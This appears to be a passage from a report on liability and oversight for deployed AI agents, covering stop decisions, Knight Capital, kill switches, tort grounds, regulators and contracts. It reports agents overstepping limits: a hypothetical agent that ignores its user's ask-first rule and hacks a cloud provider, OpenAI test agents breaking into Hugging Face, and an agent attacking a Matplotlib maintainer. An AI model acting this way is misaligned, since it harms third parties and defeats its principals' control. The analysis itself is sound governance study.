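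A night-shift worker won't know p or L, but the deployer can set bounds on them in advance. The wholesaler might know from past incidents that a fault costs at least $12,000 if it runs all night, and that a spending cap on the ordering account and the chance to return goods keep the loss below $30,000. If an overnight stop costs $600, then for any L in that range, stopping is worthwhile when p is above 5% and not worthwhile when it is below 2%. If one in ten past alarms about unusual quantities was real, the deployer can simply tell the night worker to stop the agent whenever that alarm goes off.

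However, the bounds can be loose. If two of the last 20 alarms were real, the best estimate of p is 10%, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32%. A new kind of fault has no past alarms from which to estimate p. A spending cap also doesn't limit the harm from a burst gas cartridge. The wholesaler might therefore decide to stop the agent at every alarm about goods that can injure someone.

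It can also make the decision easier by reducing C. If holding the agent's orders for half an hour costs $30 and gives enough time to check the alarm, a pause is worthwhile whenever p is above 0.25%, even at the low estimate of L. A deployer whose only control shuts everything down until Monday will rightly be more reluctant to use it.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In 2012, Knight Capital's trading software ran out of control. The company could see that something was wrong but still took 45 minutes to stop it. The SEC, the US securities regulator, describes the incident in detail in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

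Knight was updating its order router, a program that splits each customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to market. Knight intended the new code to replace Power Peg, a function it had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, it had moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and it never retested the function. Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July 2012, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody noticed the mistake, and no written procedure required a second person to check the work.

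At about 8:00 on 1 August, an internal system began emailing a group of staff about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30, but nobody acted on them. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't review messages of that type.

When trading began, the eighth server ran the old function. With the counter gone, it kept sending orders to buy and sell shares after Knight had filled its customers' orders. Only 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Senior staff saw an unusually large position building in one account. Knight had given that account a limit of $2 million but hadn't linked the limit to anything that could halt trading. Knight's monitoring tool raised no automatic alarms, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

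The technology team looked for the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Incoming orders then triggered Power Peg on those servers as well, which made the problem worse.

By the time the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold short about $3.15 billion of others. Halting the router didn't reverse those trades. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million on them, somewhat above the $440 million that *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* uses in its calculations.

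The SEC (2013) found that Knight had broken the market access rule, which requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to control the risks of that access. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty and hire an independent consultant to review its controls, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC said the case was its first enforcement action under the rule.

Knight bore most of the loss itself, so a lack of liability doesn't explain the delay. Its losses averaged about $10 million a minute, so a larger penalty wouldn't have given it much more reason to act. Even if its staff had thought a serious error was only 10% likely, each extra minute had an expected cost of about $1 million. The SEC found that Knight needed to tell its technology staff clearly when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Liability can give a company a reason to write such an instruction, but staff need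 to have it before an emergency starts.

### What carries over to AI agents

Much of Knight's failure could happen at a company that runs AI agents. The wholesaler could update seven copies of an agent and miss the eighth. It could send warnings to a mailbox that nobody reads, or set a spending limit that appears in a report but doesn't block the account. The SEC concluded that either a simple second check of the installation or a procedure for monitoring the emails could have prevented the event, and neither precaution depends on the type of software.

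Knight's attempted repair also shows why a deployer should stop a faulty system before trying to fix it. Going back to an earlier version can make the problem worse, as it did at Knight, where it brought more of the faulty code into use. An AI agent's earlier version may have faults too, as xAI found when an update restored some of Grok's old instructions.

Other parts of the Knight case don't carry over to AI agents. Knight's router followed fixed rules, and investigators could later trace the losses to a specific function on one server. With an agent built on a language model, the deployer may never find the cause, so waiting for a diagnosis before stopping it makes even less sense. The router also repeated the same mistake, so a check comparing the orders leaving it with those entering it would have revealed the problem quickly. A faulty agent might order too many ladles from one supplier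 and the wrong valves from another, each for a plausible reason, and no single check would catch both.

A person has a realistic chance of stopping the wholesaler's agent before the damage is large, because it takes about 30 actions in 45 minutes, while Knight's router made 4 million trades in the same time. But Knight could end the trading by disconnecting the router. An agent with logins to a dozen services may have to be disconnected from each one, so the wholesaler needs an up-to-date list of those services.

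### Who may press stop

At many companies, it isn't clear who would decide to stop an agent. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (Elsayed and Jones, 2026) draws on interviews with ten AI governance specialists and a survey of 370 executives involved in governing AI. The specialists feared agents "tasking themselves indefinitely" with no clear owner to shut them off, and one asked, "Where's the kill switch in the chain?" They worried more when an agent had permission to change data, because the company might not be able to reverse the harm.

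In the survey, 80.2% of the executives rated automatic safeguards that block an agent when it breaks a policy as critical or highly critical. These safeguards work even when the agent's owner is asleep, but someone still has to choose the policies. Both researchers work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance products and so benefits if companies take these fears seriously. Ten interviews are also too few to show how often agents lack an owner.

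Microsoft has approached the problem through both the design of its models and advice to the companies that use them. In September 2026, it published a draft code of conduct for its in-house AI. Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) linked the draft to growing concern in the industry. The 37-page draft is meant to guide model development from 2027, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026). THE Journal reported in September that the draft requires models to accept shutdown, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

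Microsoft's customers will find its models easier to stop if they behave that way, but in October its chief executive, Satya Nadella, advised companies not to depend on such assurances. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) describes a post in which he argued that companies should assume any advanced model they deploy could be compromised, and that the controls on what it can do should sit outside the model. He compared one of these controls to an emergency brake, saying an authorised person should "always be able to pause or shut down a model mid-task". He added that a model provider's assurances don't remove the deployer's responsibility.

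Microsoft sells AI to many of the companies he was addressing, so it benefits if they accept that responsibility. His argument is still sound for the off-switch, because a vendor can't know whether stopping an agent at a given moment would ruin a customer's weekend sale. But it doesn't establish who the authorised person should be.

A company can sensibly let many people pause an agent but only a few restart or retire it. If 20 of the wholesaler's employees could pause the agent, and each did so by mistake once a year at a cost of $100, the mistakes would cost $2,000 a year. That is about a fifth of the $10,080 that a single fault cost when it ran through a weekend. The written rule that lets a night worker stop the agent first and ask afterwards could cover all 20 employees.

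People outside the company may notice a fault first. A supplier who receives an order for 400 saucepans at three in the morning can't switch off the wholesaler's agent, and probably shouldn't be able to, since a competitor could abuse that power. But the agent's emails could include a telephone number for someone who can stop it. Scott Shambaugh, the Matplotlib maintainer, could only ask an anonymous operator to shut down the agent that had attacked him.

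### When stopping does harm

C includes the deployer's lost business and the cost to everyone else who depends on the agent. Suppose the wholesaler now supplies hospital kitchens, and stopping the agent would cost the wholesaler $2,000 and the hospitals $6,000. With the same alarm as before, the expected saving is still $5,000 but the total cost of stopping is $8,000, so the agent should stay on. A wholesaler that is liable for the agent's mistakes but not for late deliveries would stop it anyway. Making deployers liable for an agent's mistakes but not for the harm caused by stopping it can therefore lead them to stop agents too often.

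Some of these harms are hard to express in money. A home care company might use an agent to assign its carers' morning visits. At six o'clock, an alarm suggests that the agent is confusing two clients with the same surname. If the company leaves the agent on, one of those clients may get no visit or the wrong medicine, but shutting it down could leave 60 people waiting for help to get out of bed if the company has no other way to plan the visits.

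A fallback makes the choice much easier. If the company prints the next day's schedule every evening, it can stop the agent at six and let the carers work from paper while a manager checks the two clients by telephone. Printing the schedule takes very little work compared with dealing with 60 missed visits. A fallback will matter even more for high-risk systems once the duty to suspend in Article 26 of the AI Act applies, because deployers may then have to stop an agent even if they have not prepared.

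The fallback also has to work in practice. If nobody at the care company has planned visits by hand for two years, the staff may not remember which clients need two carers or which carers can drive. Running one morning without the agent every few months would reveal such problems while the agent was still available to help.

Stopping an agent in the middle of a task can itself cause harm. If the wholesaler's agent is moving an order to a cheaper supplier, it may have cancelled the old order but not yet placed the new one. Somebody has to check for unfinished work after every emergency stop. The deployer can reduce the problem by having the agent place the new order before it cancels the old one, so that an interruption leads to surplus goods instead of a missed delivery. When a duplicate would do more harm than an omission, as with a payment, it is safer to cancel first.

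Retirement is usually less urgent, so the deployer can give people notice. The wholesaler could tell its suppliers when the agent's mailbox will close and who will answer their messages. It could also run the agent and its replacement side by side for a month, letting only one of them place orders.

### Agents whose owner has gone

An agent can also keep running because nobody remembers it. Elsayed and Jones report that some companies have thousands of agents, many of them made by employees without technical training. These agents usually run with their creator's access rights. When the creator leaves and the company closes their account, an agent that others relied on may suddenly stop. If the account stays open, the agent keeps all the creator's access rights and has nobody to supervise it.

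Suppose a buyer at the wholesaler creates a small agent to keep a restaurant chain supplied with a particular plate, then takes another job. A year later, the chain switches to a different plate. The agent still reorders the old one when stock falls below 500, as the buyer intended. Each order is modest and goes to an approved supplier, so it triggers no alarm. Nobody notices the surplus until the warehouse runs out of shelf space.

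The wholesaler is still responsible for the agent after the buyer leaves. The wholesaler put the agent into service and the agent orders in the wholesaler's name, so the wholesaler is legally still the deployer. But nobody there knows that the agent needs to be stopped.

Nearly all the specialists Elsayed and Jones interviewed thought that a company should start with an inventory of its agents, showing who owns each one, where it runs and whether it is active. The company also needs to keep the inventory up to date, because owners leave. If a company has 1,000 agents with one owner each, and 10% of its staff leave each year, about 100 agents lose their owner annually. If each agent also had a deputy, and departures were unrelated, only about ten would lose both people in the same year. But a company that closes a whole department would lose owners and deputies together.

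An expiry date is more dependable, because it works even if nobody updates the list. The wholesaler could set every agent to stop after three months unless its owner renews it. An abandoned agent would then run for three months at most, and for about six weeks on average. Some owners would forget to renew agents that people still need, so the system should warn the owner, the deputy and the agent's regular users a few weeks before the expiry date. If an agent does essential work, such as planning care visits, the system could alert a senior manager on that date instead of stopping the agent.

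None of this helps when the deployer, such as a small firm, has gone out of business. Its agent may keep emailing people and placing orders for as long as its accounts work. The agent may eventually lose access over an unpaid bill, but it could run for months if the firm paid for a year in advance. Whoever winds up the firm can cancel the agent's access if they know it exists. Otherwise, the vendor that hosts the agent may be the only party able to stop it. The vendor could prepare for this by asking each customer once a quarter to confirm that somebody is still in charge, and pausing the agent if nobody replies after several reminders.

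## Who on the deploying side should answer

When a forgotten agent fills the wholesaler's warehouse with unwanted plates, the wholesaler bears the loss itself. If an agent harms somebody else, that person needs a legal ground for making the deployer pay. There are four main candidates:

| Ground | What the injured person has to prove | Does having been careful protect the deployer? |
|---|---|---|
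| Negligent supervision | The deployer took too little care over the agent, and this caused the harm | Yes |
| Vicarious liability, by analogy with employees | The agent did something that would have been a legal wrong if an employee had done it at work | No |
| Strict liability for a risky activity | The activity was unusually dangerous, and it caused the harm | No |
| Breach of a regulatory duty | The deployer broke a rule, and the law lets victims claim for the breach | It depends on the rule |

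### Negligent supervision

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) uses agency law, the rules that apply when one party acts on another's behalf, to analyse AI agents. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, which Kolt treats as the most authoritative text, makes a principal (the party the agent acts for) liable for harm that results from its own negligence in selecting, training, supervising or retaining an agent. Supervising and retaining correspond closely to a deployer's decisions to monitor an AI agent and keep it running.

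An AI agent isn't an agent in this legal sense, because the Restatement's definition requires both parties to consent. This matters little here, because the claim is about the deployer's own carelessness, and ordinary negligence law also covers careless use of a tool.

IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) records the views of more than 20 members of Singapore's legal community, most of whom thought that existing law, such as contract and negligence, could deal with many cases. In negligence, the injured person has to show that the deployer owed them a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused a foreseeable type of harm. The way the harm happened usually doesn't have to be foreseeable. For example, a company can foresee that its trading agent may cause financial losses, even if it never imagines the agent stealing from other users' accounts.

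The claim is strongest against a deployer that knew of a specific danger, like the purchasing manager who read the alert about the gas valve and left the agent running. It is much weaker when the injured person can't show what better supervision would have changed. If a fault leads to 48 harmful orders in 12 hours, and a reasonable deployer would have stopped the agent after half an hour, the deployer's carelessness caused only about 46 of those orders. A supplier that lost money on one of the first two has no claim on this ground.

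Causation can be even harder to prove for a single harmful order. If proper night cover would have had a 40% chance of stopping the gas valve before it reached the restaurant, a court that requires the cook to prove causation on the balance of probabilities would award nothing, however careless the wholesaler was. Herbosch compares AI's causation problems to those in medical malpractice, where it can be unclear whether treatment would have changed a patient's recovery. Some American courts compensate patients for the lost chance. On that approach, the cook would receive 40% of the €30,000 loss, or €12,000.

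### Vicarious liability, as if the agent were an employee

If a purchasing clerk carelessly orders the wrong valve, the cook can claim from the wholesaler without proving that anyone supervised the clerk badly. The cook only has to show that the clerk committed a legal wrong in the course of the job. A wholesaler that replaces the clerk with an AI agent saves a salary, and it is hard to see why the cook should lose the claim. The analogy works best for an agent that does a job an employee used to do. Holding the wholesaler liable for the agent in the same way would also cover all 48 harmful orders, including the two that no reasonable supervision would have stopped.

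The main objection to vicarious liability is that it depends on someone else having committed a wrong, and software can't commit one. A court could compare the agent's conduct with what a competent employee would have done, but agents make different mistakes from people. An agent that gets one order in 5,000 wrong may be much safer than a clerk who gets one in 500 wrong, even if its rare mistakes would look inexcusable in a person.

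It's also unclear who the employer would be. The wholesaler gives the agent its daily work, but the vendor trained it and can retrain it. Courts face a similar problem when an agency lends a worker to another firm, and they look at who controlled the work. Under that test, the wholesaler could be responsible for a badly chosen spending limit and the vendor for a misread quantity.

Employers also influence employees in ways that don't work on software. Kolt argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may be ineffective for agents that act very quickly and whose decisions people can't interpret. As DeBardeleben points out, employees know that misusing their authority may cost them their careers, while an agent has no career to protect. This weakens the analogy between agents and employees but strengthens the case for making the deployer pay. Liability can't deter the agent, so it has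 to influence the people who decide what the agent may do.

### Strict liability for a risky activity

In the English case *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), water from a new reservoir flooded a neighbouring mine. Under the resulting rule, a landowner who brings something dangerous and out of the ordinary onto their land is liable if it escapes, even if they were not careless. American law has a similar rule for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Some members of IMDA's group thought the escaping water was a useful analogy for an agent that behaves unexpectedly, but others were wary of calling agents dangerous.

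The rule would fit best where an agent has an obviously dangerous ability, such as the hacking skills that OpenAI was testing when its agents broke into Hugging Face. It would be a poor fit for an agent that buys saucepans, and ordinary business agents will seem less unusual as more firms adopt them.

Strict liability gives companies a reason to take care, because they pay less when they cause less harm. The objection the group discussed, that it weakens this incentive by treating careful and careless companies alike, isn't convincing. In the exposure-window example, responding faster cut the expected loss from $1,040 a month to $40. If the wholesaler had to pay for all of that harm, it would save $1,000 a month by responding faster, whether or not a court would have called the slow response negligent.

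The stronger objection is that a deployer can't predict how much it might have to pay, because an agent's mistakes can spread to people it never dealt with. The group considered limiting strict liability to high-risk uses or to dealings with consumers, capping the amount, or covering only people within one or two steps of the agent. Each limit makes the deployer's risk more manageable by leaving some victims without full compensation.

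Herbosch would generally hold deployers liable only for carelessness, but distinguishes between people by how much control they have over the AI. A driver can choose whether to use an autonomous car, while a hospital patient may not know that anyone is using AI. If any deployers are to be strictly liable, the first should be those in the hospital's position, because the patient could neither avoid the risk nor ask to be paid for accepting it.

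### Breach of a regulatory duty

A regulator can act against a deployer even if nobody sues. In the UK, for example, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance from the CMA, the country's competition and consumer regulator, tells businesses that "if an AI agent you use does something illegal, you are responsible". The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) explains that the business is responsible even if another company designed or supplied the agent.

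The guidance also covers operational decisions. According to Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI*, businesses should have people review their agents' performance regularly and should promptly correct an agent that breaks the rules. This ground therefore applies best to a case such as a refund agent that wrongly tells thousands of customers they can't return faulty goods, while nobody checks its replies. Another law firm, Ashurst, notes that the regulator can fine a company up to 10% of its global turnover, so the maximum for a retailer with a turnover of £20 million would be £2 million.

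The main objection is that fines go to the state, so the customers may still need a separate claim to recover their money. Data protection law gives people a right to compensation, but the EU AI Act's duties on deployers don't.

Some duties also depend on what a person intended. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, the law professor Paul Ohm argued before a US Senate subcommittee that hacking laws are poorly equipped to deal with AI agents. The main federal statute applies to a person who "intentionally" accesses a computer. If an agent breaks into a computer and nobody intended it to, a prosecutor may have nobody to charge.

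Singapore's courts faced a related problem with simpler software in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a technical failure at a cryptocurrency exchange, a trader's program sold Ethereum for Bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange argued that the trades were an obvious mistake and not binding. The majority considered what the programmer knew when writing the program, found that the programmer had not known of any mistake, and upheld the trades. IMDA's group doubted that this approach would suit an AI agent, which may make choices its programmer never considered.

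### What the UK and US regulators have said

The UK's regulators have repeatedly rejected autonomy as an excuse. Neely (2026), in *AI agents*, reports that Richard Nevinson of the ICO, the data protection regulator, said in October 2026 that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". Hodge (2026), in *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO*, describes the same message as a strong warning to companies that handle personal data. But the ICO has opened a call for evidence on AI agents to inform new guidance and a statutory code, so it evidently doesn't think existing law answers every question.

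The ICO, the CMA, the financial regulator FCA and the communications regulator Ofcom then published a joint statement on 30 October, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026). It explains how existing law applies to personal AI agents, which act for individuals, and how the regulators will work together. It doesn't create a new duty or a right to compensation. In a letter on 16 November, DRCF (2026) told ministers what it expects of the firms that bring these agents to market.

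A week later, the FCA published its own expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). According to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026), the regulator reminded firms that their obligations remain with the business and its senior managers.

In the United States, Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chairman Andrew Ferguson made a similar argument at a Reuters event on 25 September. He said nobody would ask "what do we do about the tool?" if a tool did what someone told it to do. Hennis (2026), in *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction*, reports that Ferguson also objected to saying that agents "break loose". Some companies had claimed that nobody could control their systems, but Ferguson said it was later clear from the logs that the systems had done what people told them to do.

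Ferguson made these remarks at a conference, and he didn't think it was time for new laws. But the FTC was already using its existing powers. BNN Bloomberg's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported an industry-wide investigation five days after he spoke.

Ferguson's comparison works well when an agent follows a harmful instruction, but less well for the gas valve, because the wholesaler told its agent to keep valves in stock and never told it to ignore pressure ratings. The comparison is also little help with failures to act. A manager who gave a sensible instruction in March and ignored every alert in April would look blameless in a record that contained only instructions.

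### California's AB 316

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The legislature passed this rule as AB 316, and it is now section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, which FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* reproduces.

Suppose the burned cook sues the wholesaler in California. The wholesaler could make some arguments but not others:

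| The wholesaler's argument | Allowed? |
|---|---|
| The agent chose the valve by itself, so the wholesaler isn't liable | No |
| A faulty stove caused the fire, and the valve made no difference | Yes, as evidence about causation |
| Nobody could have foreseen that the agent would ignore pressure ratings | Yes, as evidence about foreseeability |
| The vendor or the restaurant was mostly at fault | Yes, as evidence of others' fault |

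The section doesn't itself make the wholesaler liable, so the cook must still prove every element of a claim such as negligence. If the wholesaler supervised the agent with reasonable care, a claim for negligent supervision fails, even though the wholesaler can't raise the agent's autonomy as a defence.

The rule matters most when the cook has proved everything else. Without it, the wholesaler could argue that the agent's own choice broke the chain of causation between the manager's carelessness and the burn. The section also lets a defendant argue that another "person or entity" was at fault, but an AI agent is presumably neither. A jury might assign 70% of the fault to the wholesaler and 30% to the vendor, but it couldn't reduce both shares by assigning half to the agent.

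Defendants cannot argue that the agent acted autonomously, but they can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what it did. Since the agent's autonomy may be the main reason nobody foresaw it, defendants may still be able to make much of the barred argument this way. Courts will have to separate the two arguments. If they accept general unpredictability as a complete answer, the section will achieve very little.

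### The dispute in the European Parliament

The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have given injured people more help than AB 316 does. If a claimant proved that the user of a high-risk system had failed to monitor it as instructed, or to suspend it when required, a court could in some circumstances have presumed that this failure caused the harmful output. The claimant would then not have had to prove causation, which is one of the hardest parts of a negligent supervision claim. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

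Members of the European Parliament disagree about reviving the withdrawn AI liability rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes a debate on 22 October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared harmful AI to a phone charger that explodes and asked for a liability act that would also cover the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act.

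Some of the disagreement is within parties. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has said that the AI Act can deal with the risks of autonomous agents, according to Jahangir's interview with Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance. But Uuk lists Axel Voss, a centre-right MEP, among those who see gaps in the law.

Kokalari's answer doesn't help someone injured by a careless deployer, because the AI Act gives that person no right to compensation and its main duties on deployers don't apply yet. Van Sparrentak's comparison is weak because an exploding charger is a defective product, and the new product liability directive already covers defective software. The withdrawn proposal would instead have helped people prove claims based on fault, including those against deployers. If a new act covers only the companies that build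 AI, it won't help an injured person prove that a deployer's poor monitoring caused the harm.

### The responsibility gap

These rules are all about who should pay, but whether anyone deserves blame is a harder philosophical problem. In *The responsibility gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) argued that people who make or operate learning machines can't always predict what the machines will do, so it can be unfair to hold them responsible. He thought society would have to either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

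Applied to the gas valve, the argument runs as follows:

1. A person is to blame for something only if they had control over it and knew, or should have known, what might happen.
2. No person chose this valve, and no person could have predicted that the agent would choose it.
3. The agent isn't the kind of thing that can deserve blame.
4. So nobody is to blame for the cook's burns.

The usual reply is that the argument is about the wrong act. The purchasing manager didn't choose the valve, but did read the alert on Friday evening and decide to leave the agent running. That decision was under the manager's control, and the manager knew what might follow. People reason the same way about drunk drivers, who may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash but could have chosen not to drive.

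DeBardeleben applies similar reasoning to the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody directed the agents step by step, but "human choices defined the episode". OpenAI told the agents to look for advanced exploits, made them less likely to refuse and relied on containment that failed. Calling the agents "rogue" draws attention away from those choices.

This reply covers many of the cases in which an agent surprises everyone, but it fails when no reasonable monitoring would have revealed the fault. Suppose the wholesaler's agent chooses an unsafe part in one action out of 200,000, when a supplier's page lists two pressure ratings. At 960 actions a day, the fault would appear about once every seven months. The wholesaler would need to test nearly 139,000 actions, or almost five months of normal work, to have an even chance of seeing it once. The order would look ordinary in the log. If the wholesaler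 tested and monitored its agent sensibly, it was reasonable to keep the agent running, and nobody at the wholesaler is to blame.

Some members of IMDA's group would disagree with that conclusion. They argued that because everyone knows agents behave unpredictably, anyone who uses one has foreseen that it might do something unexpected and has accepted the risk. But everyone also knows that careful drivers sometimes have accidents, and few people would blame a careful driver merely for having driven.

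The reply is also weaker when some people have the knowledge and others have the control. At OpenAI, for example, the leaders who restarted the tests had missed or misunderstood what another team saw. Perhaps no single person had enough information and authority to deserve most of the blame. It can still make sense to blame the organisation, which had both but failed to bring them together.

The responsibility gap is therefore real but smaller than Matthias suggested, and it doesn't determine who should pay. The cook's burns cost €30,000 whether or not anyone deserves blame. The wholesaler chose to run the agent and profits from it, which is a reason to make the wholesaler pay even if none of its staff did anything wrong.

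### Executives, owners, engineers and night staff

When the wholesaler is liable, the company normally pays, even if an employee made the mistake. It still has to decide who must explain the failure and whether to discipline anyone. It is fair to hold people answerable for a decision to the extent that they had the authority to make it, the information to make it well and the resources to carry it out.

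| Person | Authority | Information | Resources | Should answer for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive | Decides which jobs agents get | Mostly other people's reports | Controls the budget | Giving an agent work the company can't afford to supervise |
| Named owner | Sets limits and approves changes and restarts | Knows the business and the agent's history | Whatever the executive provides | Unsafe limits and known problems left alone |
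| Engineer | Changes settings and access | Knows the technical risks best | Time and tools for testing | Faulty work, and dangers they found but didn't report |
| Night-shift reviewer | Can pause the agent | What the alert shows | One shift | Ignoring a clear alert they had time to read |

Suppose the agent sends 200 alerts in one night, and the reviewer misses the one about the gas valve. Checking each alert takes three minutes, so checking them all would take ten hours, but the shift lasts eight. The reviewer can't fairly answer for the failure and would only be taking the blame for others. If the owner had asked for a second reviewer and the executive had refused, the executive should answer for it. If the owner knew about the backlog and told nobody, the owner should answer for it. If the engineer knew that a simple change would remove most of the false alerts and didn't mention it, the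 engineer shares the responsibility.

If the reviewer instead received five alerts, read the one about the valve, understood it and went back to watching a film, the reviewer should answer to the company. The cook would still claim from the wholesaler, because an employer is vicariously liable for an employee's carelessness at work.

Neely advises companies to name an accountable owner for every agent they deploy. This prevents everyone from assuming that someone else is watching, but it doesn't give the owner any power. An owner who can't stop the agent or pay for an alarm can only take the blame when something goes wrong. The company should therefore record what each owner may decide and spend, as well as their name.

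The owner shouldn't have complete control either. DeBardeleben argues that a process that proposes an action shouldn't be the only one to approve and audit it, and the same reasoning applies to people. If the owner's bonus depends on the money the agent saves, somebody else should help decide whether to restart the agent after an incident.

Executives can't follow every alert, but they decide how problems reach them. They therefore have a good excuse if staff misled them about an agent, but not if they never arranged to receive reports. British financial regulation works similarly. When a firm breaks the rules, the FCA can take action against the senior manager responsible for that part of the business if the manager didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it. Most companies outside finance have no equivalent, so their executives' responsibility for agents depends largely on what the board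 demands.

### Individuals and small firms

Someone who runs a personal agent at home is the executive, owner, engineer and reviewer, often without the technical knowledge for any of those jobs. IMDA's group discussed a hypothetical user, Alice, who tells her agent to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight, and to ask before doing anything sensitive. The agent needs a document with her details, but the cloud company that stores it is down for maintenance. The agent recognises that it should ask, but reasons that Alice is asleep and the class may soon be full, so it hacks into the cloud company. This exposes other people's documents, and some of those people become victims of identity theft.

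Suppose 500 people lose $2,000 each and the cloud company loses $200,000, for a total of $1.2 million. If Alice has $20,000 in savings, making her fully liable would ruin her and cover less than 2% of the losses.

It would also be unfair, because Alice took a sensible precaution and the agent ignored it. The group suggested judging people like her by the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user", and worried about the burden of constantly watching a general-purpose agent. Legislators have made similar distinctions. The AI Act doesn't treat people as deployers when they use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have applied its presumption of causation to private users only if they had materially interfered with the system's operation or failed to set conditions they were required and able to set.

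A lenient standard wouldn't excuse every private user. The operator of the agent that attacked the Matplotlib maintainer barely supervised it, and nobody needs technical training to see that this is risky.

Small firms are a harder case, because they run agents for profit but may have few more resources than Alice. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, criticises large developers' freedom to pass liability to deployers, who often have less power and are not in the best position to prevent harm. It concludes that responsibility should lie with those best able to prevent it.

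Small firms shouldn't be exempt altogether, because the people their agents harm are no less injured, and a large company could avoid liability by running its riskiest agents through a tiny subsidiary. A bakery with three employees can't staff a night shift, but it can give its ordering agent a low spending limit and switch it off at closing time. A court could accept these cheaper precautions as reasonable. A business that can't afford to repair its delivery van's brakes shouldn't run the van, and likewise the bakery shouldn't give an agent a job that can't be done safely without someone watching at night.

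Some victims would still go uncompensated because a careful individual or small firm doesn't owe them for their losses or can't pay. The group considered the option of making a single party compensate the victims first and then recover shares from the others. For a consumer product such as Alice's, the company that supplied the agent is the obvious choice. If it had a million users, the $1.2 million would come to $1.20 per user. The supplier could also redesign the agent so that it can't act without approval while its user is asleep, which Alice couldn't do.

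Making the supplier pay first would probably take legislation. The group doubted that a supplier owes a duty of care to every stranger its agent might harm, and the supplier's terms made Alice responsible for everything the agent did. The victims never agreed to those terms, so the terms can't take away their claims, but the supplier could still rely on the terms to try to recover the money from Alice. The law would need to limit such terms, or Alice could still end up paying.

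The arrangement also depends on having a supplier that can pay. The agent that attacked the Matplotlib maintainer ran on OpenClaw, a free open-source program. With software like that, an injured person may be able to claim only from the operator, and the operator in the Matplotlib case never gave a name.

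## How contracts and insurance divide the losses

Alice's agreement with her agent's supplier could make her bear the cost of her victims' claims, though it couldn't take those claims away. Business contracts work in much the same way. The wholesaler and its vendor can't contract away the burned cook's claim, because the cook never signed the contract. They can largely decide which of them bears the cost in the end, and either can pay an insurer to take on part of it.

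### Claims by outsiders and claims between the two companies

Under Article 15 of the European Union's product liability directive, a vendor can't use a contract to limit or exclude its liability to an injured person, even if that person signed the contract. A self-employed caterer who accepted the vendor's terms, including a cap on liability, could still claim in full for a burn that a defective agent caused.

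Article 15 protects only claims under the directive, and the directive doesn't cover most business losses. Nor does the article protect a negligence claim against the wholesaler, but for that claim the cook can rely on the general principle that a contract between two companies can't take away a third party's rights.

In the gas valve example, the vendor owed the cook €30,000 and might have recovered €20,000 of it from the wholesaler. A contract can change how much the vendor recovers, but the cook still receives €30,000. If the wholesaler had promised to cover such claims, the vendor could recover the full €30,000. If the vendor had agreed not to seek repayment, it would recover nothing.

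The directive expressly allows one agreement of this kind. If a very small software firm built the agent's alarm, the vendor can make a binding agreement under Article 12(2) not to recover compensation from that firm. The cook could still sue the firm directly.

National law restricts some terms between companies too. English courts, for example, can refuse to enforce an unreasonable limit on liability in a company's standard terms.

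### Terms that leave an agent's mistakes with the customer

A software contract usually divides losses in four ways:

- A warranty is a promise about the product, such as that it will work as the manual describes.
- An exclusion rules out certain losses, often lost profit.
- A cap sets the most that one side has to pay, often a year's fees.
- An indemnity makes one side cover certain claims against the other.

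Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, observe that AI providers often exclude indirect losses, which leaves users uncompensated. They also cite Microsoft's 2023 commitment to customers who face intellectual property claims over its AI. Such a commitment helps if an agent copies someone's photograph into a brochure, but not if it orders the wrong gas valve.

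American banks have recently written some of the bluntest terms about agents. The banks don't supply these agents, which act on their customers' accounts. Hong's *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (2026) reports that on 13 October 2026 JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank was blocking outside agents from customers' accounts because of the security risk.

JPMorgan then changed the terms of its digital services on 27 October. Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, reports that customers who let in an outside AI anyway accept all the risks and losses, even if the agent does something they never intended. Similarly, JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of use* for its website make anyone who uses an AI agent "responsible for any actions or errors" that result when the agent misinterprets instructions or exceeds its authority. The bank may cut off an agent at any time, and it excludes liability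 for lost profits.

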